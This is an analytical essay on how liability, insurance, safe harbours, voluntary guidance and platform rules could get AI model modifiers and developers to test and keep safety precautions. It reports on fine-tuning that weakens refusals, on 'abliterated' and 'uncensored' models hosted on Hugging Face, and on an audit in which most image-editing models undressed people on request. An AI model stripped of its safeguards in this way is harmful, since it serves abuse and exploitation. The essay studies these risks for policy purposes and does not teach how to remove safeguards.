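The prospect of paying compensation can lead people to take precautions before anyone is hurt. Economists worked out when this happens long before people began fine-tuning language models.

### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation that sets precautions in advance, and gives four tests for choosing between them.

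1. Who knows more about the risk? Liability leaves firms to choose their own precautions, which is an advantage if they understand their activities better than the government does. A regulator that cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.
2. Can the injurer pay? Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.
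3. Will anyone sue? Victims may not know who harmed them, or may each have lost too little to justify the cost of a claim.
4. What does each system cost to run? Courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while a regulator also has to supervise people who never cause any. But each claim is expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

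Shavell thought existing practice broadly fitted these tests, because governments mostly leave everyday accidents to liability and directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

### A worked example

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses the middle two tests as a formula. A firm that must pay for any harm it causes will choose the level of care *x* that minimises

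*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *x* is also the cost of the care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, *q* is the chance that a victim sues, *h* is the harm and *y* is the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because the firm can't pay more than it has. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two formulas match only if a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full.

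Suppose testing and repairing a modified model costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a $50 million harm from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. This prevents expected harm of $450,000 (0.9 percent of $50 million), so the precaution is well worth it for society. But a modifier with $2 million in assets can lose only $2 million. The precaution saves it 0.9 percent of that, or $18,000, so it skips the precaution even if it is certain to be sued after a harm. It would need about $11 million in assets to break even on the precaution.

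A firm that can pay the full $50 million may still skip the precaution if victims seldom sue. The precaution saves the firm $135,000 if victims sue 30 percent of the time, which is enough for the firm to take it, but only $90,000 if they sue 20 percent of the time, which is not. Limited assets and infrequent suits also compound each other. A firm that faces a suit half the time would need about $22 million in assets before it had reason to take the precaution, twice as much as a firm that is certain to face one.

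These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so taking the precaution removes its entire expected liability. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that this makes the judgment-proof problem somewhat milder. A modifier with $10.5 million in assets would save $105,000 by taking the precaution under negligence, but only $94,500 under strict liability. The modifier with $2 million would still have too little incentive to take it, because it expects to lose only $20,000 by being careless.

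Courts could in principle make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If one victim in five sues, multiplying damages by five makes the expected payment equal to the harm. In this example the bill would be $250 million, which would strengthen the incentive for a very large company but not for one with only $2 million to lose.

In Shavell's model, liability alone is best only if victims always sue and firms can always pay. When liability gives firms a weaker but still substantial incentive, it is best to combine it with regulation, because regulation sets a minimum and the prospect of liability leads the firms that pose larger risks to do more. When the incentive is very weak, liability adds nothing to regulation. The model leaves out the cost of running either system. If that cost is included, liability alone can be the better choice even when it works imperfectly, especially if harm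 is rare and a regulator would have to supervise thousands of harmless modifiers to prevent it.

### Large developers, small businesses and anonymous individuals

A large upstream developer does well on most of the tests for ordinary harm, meaning injury or loss that a typical business could pay for. It knows its original model better than any regulator does, has money, and is easy to find. Its incentive is weakest on the third test, because a person injured by a modified model has a much harder case against the original developer than against the company that modified it. The developer may also know little about what modifiers do with its model.

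Liability is a weaker incentive to prevent catastrophic harm, because an attack on a power grid or the release of a dangerous pathogen could cost more than even a large developer owns. Governments may also know things about such threats that developers do not, and in an extension of Shavell's model, firms that underestimate a risk take too little care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition for market share and overconfidence in a young industry further weaken the leading developers' incentives to prevent catastrophes.

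For a small business, the size of the harm can decide whether liability works. Suppose the coaching company described earlier has $2 million in assets, a user's injury would cost $500,000, and a $5,000 test would cut the chance of that injury from 10 percent to 1 percent. Even if injured users sue only 30 percent of the time, the test reduces the company's expected liability by $13,500, which is more than the test costs. The same company would ignore the $50 million risk. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds this judgment-proof problem among start-ups that offer legal help through AI, because their potential liability far exceeds their funds.

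The company will run the $5,000 test only if it knows why the test is worthwhile. If it believes that training on harmless conversations cannot weaken a model's safeguards, it will see no saving in running the test. A government or an upstream developer may understand the risk better than the company does. Sharing that information could solve this problem without a binding rule, but it would not help if the company had too few assets to pay for the harm.

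Some ordinary harms also lead to few lawsuits. Someone unfairly rejected by a modified lending model may never learn why, and may have lost less than it would cost to sue. A thousand such rejections could add up to serious harm and still give the lender little reason to take care.

Liability gives an anonymous individual little reason to take care, whatever the size of the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers whom victims cannot find from injurers who cannot pay, two groups that economists had often treated as one. Compulsory insurance and criminal penalties can help with injurers who cannot pay, but authorities can enforce them only against people they can find.

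A rule on anonymous modifiers would run into the same obstacle as liability, so the failure of liability is a poor argument for such a rule, though it may be an argument for acting on someone else. In an earlier survey also called *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) discusses vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for harm that another causes. It works best when the party who pays has some control over the other, as an employer has over its staff. The developer of a closed model has that kind of control over customers who fine-tune it. For an open-weight developer, vicarious liability would mainly affect whether it publishes the weights.

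### Compulsory insurance

A firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause has little reason to buy insurance against it. If someone with $30,000 buys full coverage for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have paid themselves. Governments often require insurance for this reason, as most American states do for drivers.

Compulsory insurance can correct the incentive in the worked example. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, full cover for the $50 million harm would cost $500,000 without the precaution and $50,000 with it. The modifier with $2 million would save $450,000 in premiums by spending $100,000, so it would take the precaution. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the precaution was taken. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the modifier loses even the $18,000 incentive it had without insurance. Shavell's 1986 paper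 proves more generally that compulsory full cover leads firms to take no care when insurers cannot observe it.

An insurer could check some of a modifier's precautions fairly cheaply. It could run the same refusal tests on the original and modified models and charge more if safety had fallen. The insurer would have more trouble judging whether a firm monitors its users or responds to complaints. Tests can also miss the relevant harm, as general refusal tests did with the lending model that gave discriminatory answers.

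Compulsory insurance could also shut out useful firms. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, points out that a business may bring benefits greater than the harm it is likely to cause and still be unable to afford the premium in advance. The best requirement may therefore be cover for less than the full harm. That would keep more small modifiers in business but weaken their incentive to prevent the largest losses.

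Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the cover, and many are moving to exclude AI-related harm. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI in commercial liability policies. One removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a firm's products, which is the cover the coaching company would need. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and the regulators approved more than 80 percent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

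Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use these clauses. Older policies may still cover AI because they do not mention it, and some insurers may charge more rather than exclude the risk. Specialist firms such as Testudo, whose chief executive spoke to S&P Global, are entering the market. A small firm that loses its cover has more of its own money at stake and so more reason to test its model, but a person it injures is less likely to receive full compensation.

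Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund his paper, opposes a broad insurance requirement covering routine risks. He argues that customers and ordinary liability already give firms some reason to avoid small product accidents, so insurers can add little. He prefers a narrow requirement for a few major developers, covering only catastrophic risks, through a specialised insurer that the developers might own jointly. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), he modelled a similar scheme on nuclear power. Frontier developers would have to carry insurance, and their liability for catastrophic harm would be limited, strict and exclusive.

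Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, whoever else was at fault. That makes sense for a nuclear plant with one operator, but if it covered an open-weight model that somebody else altered, it would free the careless modifier from liability and hold the developer liable for a change it could not prevent. Trout himself does not regard the scheme as a substitute for regulation.

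### Strict liability and a presumption of causation

Some reformers would go beyond the EU's rules on defective products and hold AI developers strictly liable for harm. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, so more of them would probably sue. Firms would also have to pay for harm that occurs despite every reasonable precaution, which gives them a reason to consider whether an activity is worth doing at all. This incentive matters for open-weight developers because they can take few precautions after release.

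Courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell accepts the first condition but rejects the second because it exempts common dangerous activities such as hunting and construction. Most fine-tuning would not be dangerous enough to meet the first condition. Releasing the weights of a highly capable model is a better candidate for strict liability.

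One objection to strict liability is that a developer who gives a model away captures only a small part of its value, so having to pay for all the harm might lead it to withhold a model that would do more good than harm. Strict liability also doesn't solve the problem of firms with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, and in the worked example it slightly weakened the incentive for firms just below the threshold.

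A narrower reform is to presume causation and leave the defendant to disprove it, as the EU's product liability rules already allow in some complex cases. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes such presumptions as part of a wider move to shift the burden of proof from people harmed by AI to its developers and the businesses that use it. If the change raised the chance of a successful claim from 20 to 30 percent, the solvent firm in the worked example would take the precaution, but the firm with $2 million would not do so even if every claim succeeded.

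The presumption could make firms pay for harm they did not cause. Shavell's 2008 survey gives the example of a polluter that has to pay for every case of cancer in the area, including those with other causes, and may have to close a worthwhile factory. He thinks this matters less under negligence, because a firm can avoid the extra liability by taking care. That is a reason to limit the presumption to modifiers who failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as comparing their model with the original.

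### Protection in return for meeting a standard

Other proposals, called safe harbours, offer firms less liability if they meet a safety standard. Schwartzstein and Shleifer support safe harbours on economic grounds, arguing that the risk of litigation can discourage a firm too much when its innovation is worth more to society than to the firm. They argue that meeting a standard should sometimes rule out a claim and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

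Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a government license private bodies to write safety standards for leading AI developers and audit those that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. They would lose this protection if they behaved recklessly or deceitfully, and it would not cover a model that escaped the developer's control. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate victims of phone fraud. The comparison is imperfect, since an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help with some frauds.

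The scheme can appeal only to firms whose expected liability exceeds the cost of meeting the standard. In the worked example, the careless modifier with $2 million expects to lose at most $20,000, so it would not spend $100,000 to meet a standard. A large developer might well join, but anyone harmed by misuse of its model would then lose their claim against the developer, which could pay, and might be left with only a claim against a modifier that could not.

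An article in The Dispatch raises a different objection, that private governance works only while liability is burdensome enough for firms to want protection from it. If a government made the courts faster or more predictable, firms would have less reason to join. The article also warns that officials who leave the work to private bodies may stop learning about the technology themselves. On the wider concern about government, Ball answers that private bodies could keep up with AI better than an agency could, and that competition between them would encourage better methods. Because competition could also lead them to offer easier audits, his plan lets the government withdraw their licences.

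*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute in October 2026, proposes an antitrust safe harbour. It would give American AI companies the legal permission they want to cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. In return, companies that used this permission would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. People harmed by a modified version could still sue for compensation. The plan would give modifiers more capable American models to work with, so the risk from modified versions would depend heavily on whether evaluators tried to remove each model's safeguards or tested only the version its developer had prepared.

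## How voluntary guidance can change what developers do

Some official guidance already advises developers to test versions of a model that an attacker might create. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to fine-tune a model as part of testing it. Developers don't have to follow this advice, but it can still change what they do if it teaches them something, or if a court, a customer or a hosting platform starts to expect them to follow it.

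### What the guidance asks for

NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-1, has seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse before training to publishing how the developer manages the risk. It is mainly for firms that train original models. It recommends that they adjust prompts, add scaffolding and fine-tune the model to find out the most it can do, and that they allow for attackers who could put in more effort than the testers did. It also suggests trying to break the safeguards at each level of access an attacker might have, up to possession of the weights. For an open-weight model, this means finding out what an attacker could turn it into by modifying it.

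The draft has one short paragraph for modifiers, application developers and deployers. They can use the original developer's information as "a starting point for managing misuse risk" and review the rest of the guidelines if necessary. The draft covers only deliberate misuse, and it follows an executive order that defined the relevant models as having "at least tens of billions of parameters". If the coaching company described earlier had fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on harmless conversations, it would have found little in the draft about its problem.

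The draft also seems to have stalled. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). No final version appears to have followed, and NIST's later announcements concern other work, such as CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. President Trump revoked the executive order the same month the second draft came out.

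The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, gives modifiers more attention. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) divide 15 precautions among the developers, modifiers, hosts and application builders who handle an open-weight model. They ask modifiers to add filters suited to the intended use, keep evaluating the model's answers, and monitor for incidents. They give the original developer the main responsibility for safety testing in general, and the modifier a secondary one. They also warn that when many organisations share responsibility, some of the work may go undone.

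Williams and colleagues propose separate lists for upstream developers and modifiers. Most items on one list have a counterpart on the other.

| Subject | Upstream developer | Modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Publish a use policy that sets out any prohibited modifications | Choose models whose developers have a use policy, and follow it |
| Documentation | Share information about risks and label versions clearly | Choose models with technical documentation, and update it after a change |
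| Incidents | Encourage reports about modified versions | Choose models whose developers accept reports, and report promptly |
| Risky changes | Warn modifiers whose changes seem to have raised the risk | Avoid changes likely to raise the risk, where possible |
| Testing | Provide or recommend tests for modified models | Assess any change suspected of raising the risk, and deploy only if the risk can be made acceptable |
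| Wider work | Fund research on stronger safeguards and tell policymakers which changes are most dangerous | None |

The modifier's entry on testing is weak because it calls for an assessment only when the modifier suspects a problem, and a firm that thinks harmless data cannot weaken safeguards will not suspect one. Better guidance would advise every modifier to put the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning, and to include requests specific to its trade, because general tests alone missed most of the damage in the lending model described earlier.

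### Advice and information for careful modifiers

Guidance helps most directly when a modifier wants to be careful but does not know what to check. The coaching company had good reason to pay for the $5,000 test described earlier but might not have known it, and could have learned this from one page of clear advice. This works only if the guidance recommends a particular test and the modifier finds the advice and has the staff to follow it. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that safety measures for a particular use can strain smaller organisations. Neither they nor Williams and colleagues report how many modifiers follow such advice.

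Williams and colleagues also think guidance could help modifiers press upstream developers for information about risks. A modifier might want to know which safety tests the developer ran, and whether the safeguards are in the weights or in a separate filter that does not come with the download. Modifiers have some bargaining power if they spend heavily on a closed model, as a bank might, but usually none if they downloaded the model for free.

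Three of the five recommendations for modifiers ask them to choose only models whose developers provide a use policy, documentation or a way to report incidents. If enough modifiers did so, developers competing for users would have a reason to provide these things. This would take an open-weight developer little work, since one published document can serve everyone who downloads the model. But modifiers also choose models for their ability and price, and there is little sign that many would accept a less capable or more expensive model to get better documentation.

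### Courts and government buyers

Official guidance can affect even a firm that has never read it if a court treats the guidance as evidence of reasonable care. British courts use the Highway Code this way. Either side in a lawsuit can rely on a driver's failure to follow the Code as evidence, though that failure does not by itself make the driver liable. Parliament gave the Code this status by statute, but guidance on AI models has no such status, so a judge would have to decide how much weight it deserved.

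In the coaching company's case, the injured user's lawyer would have to find the guidance, and an expert would have to explain how it applied. The company's best argument is that few firms in its trade compare refusals before and after fine-tuning, and published advice to do so would weaken that argument. AI 800-1 would help the user less because it is an unfinished draft about deliberate misuse, and NIST says its practices "may not be appropriate for all contexts". It would be more useful against an upstream developer that had never tried fine-tuning its own model before release, particularly if the injury came from deliberate misuse.

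Guidance can also help a defendant, who can point out that it did what the government advised. This rewards careful firms, but it could also protect a firm that followed outdated advice. Ohio has had an explicit protection of this kind for data breaches since 2018. A business there has a defence to some claims if its security programme conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

Williams and colleagues say only that courts might use guidance to judge someone who modified an AI model, and no court is known to have done so. Even if courts did, guidance would have little influence on a modifier who has few assets or whom victims are unlikely to sue.

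When a government is the customer, it can act before any harm occurs. Williams and colleagues suggest that guidance for modifiers could draw on the US Office of Management and Budget's 2024 advice to federal agencies on buying AI. An agency could, for example, require a supplier to provide results from refusal tests on both the original and the modified model. The advice would then bind the supplier through its contract, and a supplier that ignored it could lose the sale.

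Buying rules depend on purchasing officials who know what to ask for and can judge the answer. They could work well for a company that adapts models for public hospitals or tax offices, and a company that sets up a testing process for one large customer may use it for others too. Williams and colleagues give no evidence that buying rules have changed how anyone modifies a model. The rules would not cover a consumer app or a hobbyist's free download.

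### What hosting platforms require

A hosting platform can make a safety precaution a condition of using its service. NIST suggests that hosts adopt terms that reduce the risk of misuse and monitor for evidence of it. Srikumar and colleagues suggest hosts might also review a model's documentation before it goes online. They note that such reviews would be awkward for developers who revise their models often, and could make a neutral platform more like a publisher.

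Hugging Face is the most important host for modifiers. According to *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit by the research group AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), it held over 2.9 million models in July 2026, as well as 1.5 million Spaces, which are small applications that let people run models in a web browser.

Its content policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record of the policy as of May 2026, also quotes bans on content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or that attempts to generate malicious code. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action". These clauses concern a model's purpose or output. None of them clearly covers a general-purpose model that has been trained to stop refusing, and none requires people who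 modify a model to test it before uploading it.

One of Hugging Face's terms comes closer to a duty on modifiers. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns about the company's compliance with Australian law. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk of people using their models to create child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The company must enforce this term when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can take action against it if it does not. The case shows that a host can set a safety condition for everyone who uploads a model, but it is weak evidence for voluntary guidance because the pressure came from a regulator with legal powers.

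Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. Civitai, another host, banned models that imitate real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users then organised to preserve the banned models by copying them to Hugging Face. A ban on one platform may therefore only move the models to another, although each move probably makes them harder for casual users to find.

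### How platforms enforce their rules

Hugging Face relies partly on users to enforce its rules. When a user reports a model's repository, a public discussion about it opens, according to the company's help page *Moderation*. An outside company, Protect AI, also scans uploaded models for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, eSafety's guide to the platform. These scans can find a virus hidden in a model's files, but they don't show whether the model will write one when asked.

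Models with weakened safeguards are easy to find on Hugging Face. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. That is about 0.2 percent of the models on the platform, not counting stripped models without such tags. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many other stripped models stayed up. Uploaders label these models themselves, so difficulty in detecting them cannot explain why they remain. Some may have legitimate uses in research, so banning the labels would affect harmless models and encourage uploaders to stop using the labels.

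To study how the makers of Spaces behave, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task in June 2026. They used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Of these, only 3 percent had any check on their output, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers then asked nine of the models behind popular image-editing Spaces to undress the person in an AI-generated picture. Seven did so after a single plain request.

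To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers also ran their own image-editing Spaces on the platform for a week, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. Of 1,081 requests, 73 percent were sexual, and 83 percent of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in a picture. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the requests and people checked only a sample. The audit shows that the platform's written policy had led very few of these small developers to add a basic precaution. It does not measure how often modification causes harm, because many Spaces run a model just as its developer released it.

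In July 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about these findings, in a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She cited press reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers used and had said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. She asked what those technical limits were and how many tools the company had identified and removed. No public total for removals is known, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of rule-breaking models the company takes down.

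Hugging Face cannot monitor a model after someone downloads it, but people use Spaces through its platform, and the audit showed that a Space's operator can record every request. Recording requests would be harder for Hugging Face than for a single operator, because Spaces run a huge variety of code written by other people. But it could start with the most popular image-editing Spaces, without needing a filter that works everywhere.

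### Trying out a rule before it becomes law

Williams and colleagues think trying out a requirement as guidance first could reduce the risk of companies moving abroad to avoid a badly designed law. Such a trial only works if the regulator publishes a specific requirement, sees who follows it and at what cost, and then decides whether to keep it.

AI 800-1 completed only the first part of that process. NIST published the original draft in July 2024. The AI Alliance, an industry group, sent detailed comments and says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second version. Consultation can therefore improve the wording of a rule, but it does not show whether developers can carry out the tests or whether the tests prevent harm. NIST does not appear to have collected that information.

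A voluntary trial can also mislead, because the firms that take part are likely to be those that already meet the requirement or could easily do so. If 20 large companies report that a test is easy, a regulator still knows little about how a company of five people would manage. It could learn more by paying a few dozen small modifiers to try the test and recording the time taken and the results.

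### Reaching modifiers who never read guidance

The main objection to guidance is that most small modifiers will never see it. Williams and colleagues themselves expect widespread adoption to be difficult, and careless modifiers are especially unlikely to look for safety advice.

Supporters of voluntary guidance usually argue that it can reach developers who never read it if someone builds it into their tools. Meta, for example, publishes Llama Guard, a free model that developers can use to filter harmful requests and answers. Firms such as Databricks and Scale AI provide services for modifying models. These services could automatically run a refusal test after each round of fine-tuning and show the result next to the model's score on its intended task. A company using the service would then see whether its model had lost safeguards, even if it hadn't thought to check.

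There is a little evidence that defaults matter. In the audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin, the few Spaces that checked their output mostly relied on a safety checker that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and very few developers built their own. But the audit did not establish how many of the other Spaces used models that also came with a checker, so it cannot show how often developers keep or remove a default precaution.

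Relying on defaults also means that a government has to persuade only the few dozen companies that make popular tools or host models, rather than hundreds of thousands of modifiers. Those companies are much easier to reach, but they may not want to add a test that slows down their customers or makes their product look unsafe. Hugging Face's change of terms in response to eSafety suggests that some companies will respond faster when a regulator has the power to act against them.

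Written advice and default settings will not stop a malicious modifier, who can ignore the advice and delete the settings. Detailed guidance may even help such a person. If an upstream developer publishes a list of the changes most likely to make its model dangerous so that careful modifiers can avoid them, malicious ones can use the same list to decide what to try. Developers could give the most sensitive details only to trusted testers, but ordinary modifiers would then get less of the information that the guidance tells them to ask for.

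## The conditions under which self-regulation works

Hugging Face and Civitai tightened their rules under outside pressure. But firms sometimes take costly precautions before anyone can force them to, and whole industries have written their own safety codes. How well such a code works depends on why firms join and what happens to members who ignore it.

### Why a firm would accept a cost that no law imposes

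Some precautions save or earn a firm more than they cost. The coaching company described earlier would save more in expected liability than its safety test would cost, so it needs information rather than pressure. Other firms find customers who will pay more for a safer product. Voluntary adoption is harder to explain when a precaution costs a firm more than it brings in. Economists often attribute it to the background threat, meaning the chance, as firms see it, that a binding rule will follow if voluntary action fails.

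In the simplest model, a firm accepts a voluntary measure if

*V* ≤ *p* × *C*

Here *V* is the cost of the measure, *p* is the chance of a binding rule without it, and *C* is what that rule would cost the firm. Suppose a rule on modification would cost an upstream developer $10 million. If the developer puts the chance of the rule at 30 percent, it will spend up to $3 million on a measure that would prevent it. If an election cuts the chance to 5 percent, the developer will spend no more than $500,000, even though the models are as dangerous as before.

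*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models this kind of bargain between a regulator and a polluter. With a single firm, there is always some agreement that leaves both sides better off. The more likely a law is, the more pollution the firm generally agrees to cut, and if a law is likely enough, the agreed cut may reach the level that would be best for society. The regulator has reason to settle for less than the law would require, because an agreement gives it a certain improvement rather than a chance of a larger one, and saves it the work of getting a law passed (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010, *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*).

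The formula assumes that one firm decides alone and that its measure removes the threat completely. Neither is true of most industries.

### How voluntary action can head off a stricter rule

A new rule usually needs somebody to campaign for it. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), firms cut pollution just enough that consumers no longer find it worthwhile to organise and lobby for a law. Firms don't need to do anything if organising is very hard for consumers, but if it is very easy, they would have to cut pollution so much that they may prefer to risk a law being passed.

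Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads firms to cut pollution voluntarily, using American releases of 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. Total releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers used as a sign of how likely regulation was. The evidence is suggestive, but conservation-minded residents can also put pressure on a local factory directly. Federal law had also required public disclosure of toxic releases since 1987, so firms were already subject to a binding rule.

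A stronger threat does not always produce more voluntary action. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, showed this with a model in which an industry can act early or do nothing and hope a campaign for regulation fails. The table applies their model to a rule that would cost the industry $10 million. It assumes a campaign costs a pressure group a tenth of what the group would gain from the full rule, and doing half of what the rule requires costs the industry a quarter as much as full compliance.

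| Chance that a campaign leads to the rule | Share of the rule's requirement that would prevent a campaign | Cost of doing that much voluntarily | Expected cost of doing nothing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 33 percent | $1.1 million | $1.5 million | Act |
| 50 percent | 80 percent | $6.4 million | $5 million | Do nothing |
| 80 percent | 88 percent | $7.7 million | $8 million | Act |

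When a campaign for a binding rule would probably fail, a modest concession from the industry is enough to discourage it. When the odds are about even, campaigners will hold off only if they already have most of what they want, so the industry does better to risk the campaign. When the rule is very likely, the industry expects to pay nearly the full cost anyway and can save a little by acting before the rule is imposed. A regulator that can bargain directly has an advantage in the middle case, because it can accept a smaller measure that the industry would still prefer to risking a campaign.

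Economists disagree about whether the public gains when firms head off a rule in this way. Maxwell and colleagues are fairly optimistic because consumers in their model remain free to campaign for a law. If consumers choose not to, the voluntary measure must be worth at least as much to them as the law they could expect to win, minus the cost of campaigning. The argument assumes that the firms' early action doesn't weaken consumers' position in any later campaign. The voluntary measure can also leave pollution control even further below the level best for society.

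Fleckinger and Glachant show how early action by a firm can hurt the public. In their model, a regulator has to work to get a law passed, and it works less hard once a firm has acted because there is less left to gain. Suppose a developer spends $1 million early and this cuts the chance of the $10 million rule from 30 to 20 percent. The most it would then agree to spend in total falls from $3 million to $2.8 million, which is 20 percent of $10 million plus 80 percent of the $1 million it has already committed. Early action harms the public when the two sides then negotiate an agreement. It helps when the regulator can only legislate, because some protection remains if the law fails. The harm also disappears if the regulator's effort affects how strict the law is rather than how likely it is to pass.

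All these models assume that other people can see the voluntary step and that firms cannot reverse it, as when a factory installs cleaner equipment. A developer's promise to test modified versions of its AI models before release may be neither visible nor permanent. If legislators accept the promise instead of passing a rule, and the developer later drops it, the public has neither the rule nor the testing.

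### Why firms stay out, or join and do little

When several firms face the same threat, each would like the others to deal with it. A firm that benefits from a joint effort without contributing is free riding. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, starts from the economist Mancur Olson's account of this problem. Olson argued in 1965 that large groups need sanctions to make members contribute, but that one or two members of a small group may have enough at stake to contribute more than their share. Later tests of his theory gave conflicting results.

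*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and makes a profit of $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16. If the firms don't make the cut themselves, the regulator will impose a tax that leaves each with $64. If they share the cut, each makes $96. If one firm makes the whole cut, it makes $84 and the other still makes $100.

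Each firm hopes the other will act, but a firm that expects the other to do nothing still prefers the $84 it makes by acting alone to the $64 it makes under the tax. So one firm meets the target and the other free rides. This costs the firm that acts $16, while sharing the cut would cost the two firms $8 in total. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm acting alone would spend $36 and make only $64, the same as under the tax, so both might refuse.

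Free riding therefore need not ruin a voluntary scheme. Dawson and Segerson find the same pattern of partial participation in a model with many firms, but each participating firm has to believe that the scheme would fail if it left. Dawson and Segerson also cite a European Environment Agency survey that found a lot of free riding among small and medium-sized firms. This may threaten an agreement's stability even if it has little effect on the results.

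Firms that do join can cause two further problems. One is adverse selection, in which poor performers join to hide their poor performance. A developer with unusually weak safeguards has a lot to gain from belonging to a respected safety scheme, especially one that admits any applicant. The other is moral hazard, in which members formally adopt a standard but do not make the effort it requires. A member that has promised to test how well its models resist tampering could try one weak attack on one model and report that it had kept its promise.

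Codes that specify procedures rather than results make it easier for a firm to comply while doing very little. King and Lenox point out that a chemical company could meet a requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Membership in a self-regulatory program can also protect a firm accused of negligence after an accident, because the firm can cite it as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A firm that did the work deserves this protection, but one that did very little can claim it too if outsiders can't tell the difference.

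### Persuasion first, with sanctions behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a way for governments to keep the advantages of voluntary action while limiting this kind of abuse. They recommended that a regulator begin with persuasion, become tougher when a firm fails to cooperate, and relent when it starts to comply.

*The Benign Big Gun* arranges the regulator's options in a pyramid. Most regulation happens at the bottom, through advice and discussion. Above that come a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its permanent loss. A second pyramid applies to whole industries. The government first invites an industry to regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to self-regulation that the state enforces, and then to ordinary regulation with increasingly automatic punishment.

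Ayres and Braithwaite give practical reasons for regulators to start gently. Litigation is expensive, and an inspectorate that punishes everyone spends its time in court instead of inspecting mines or nursing homes. Treating conscientious managers as crooks makes them resentful and less willing to do more than the law requires. Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite often saw safety managers at coal mines take an inspector aside and point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix.

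They also explain why a regulator needs several sanctions of different strengths. If its only power is to close a business, it will rarely dare to use that power, and firms will know this. A firm that expects to negotiate each demand can also save money by delaying, unless delay brings a heavier penalty.

A government that relies on guidance and existing law would lack much of the pyramid. Consumer and criminal law supply a few of the penalties, but in most places no authority can warn or fine a company just for not testing its modified model. A credible promise to legislate if guidance fails could fill part of this gap.

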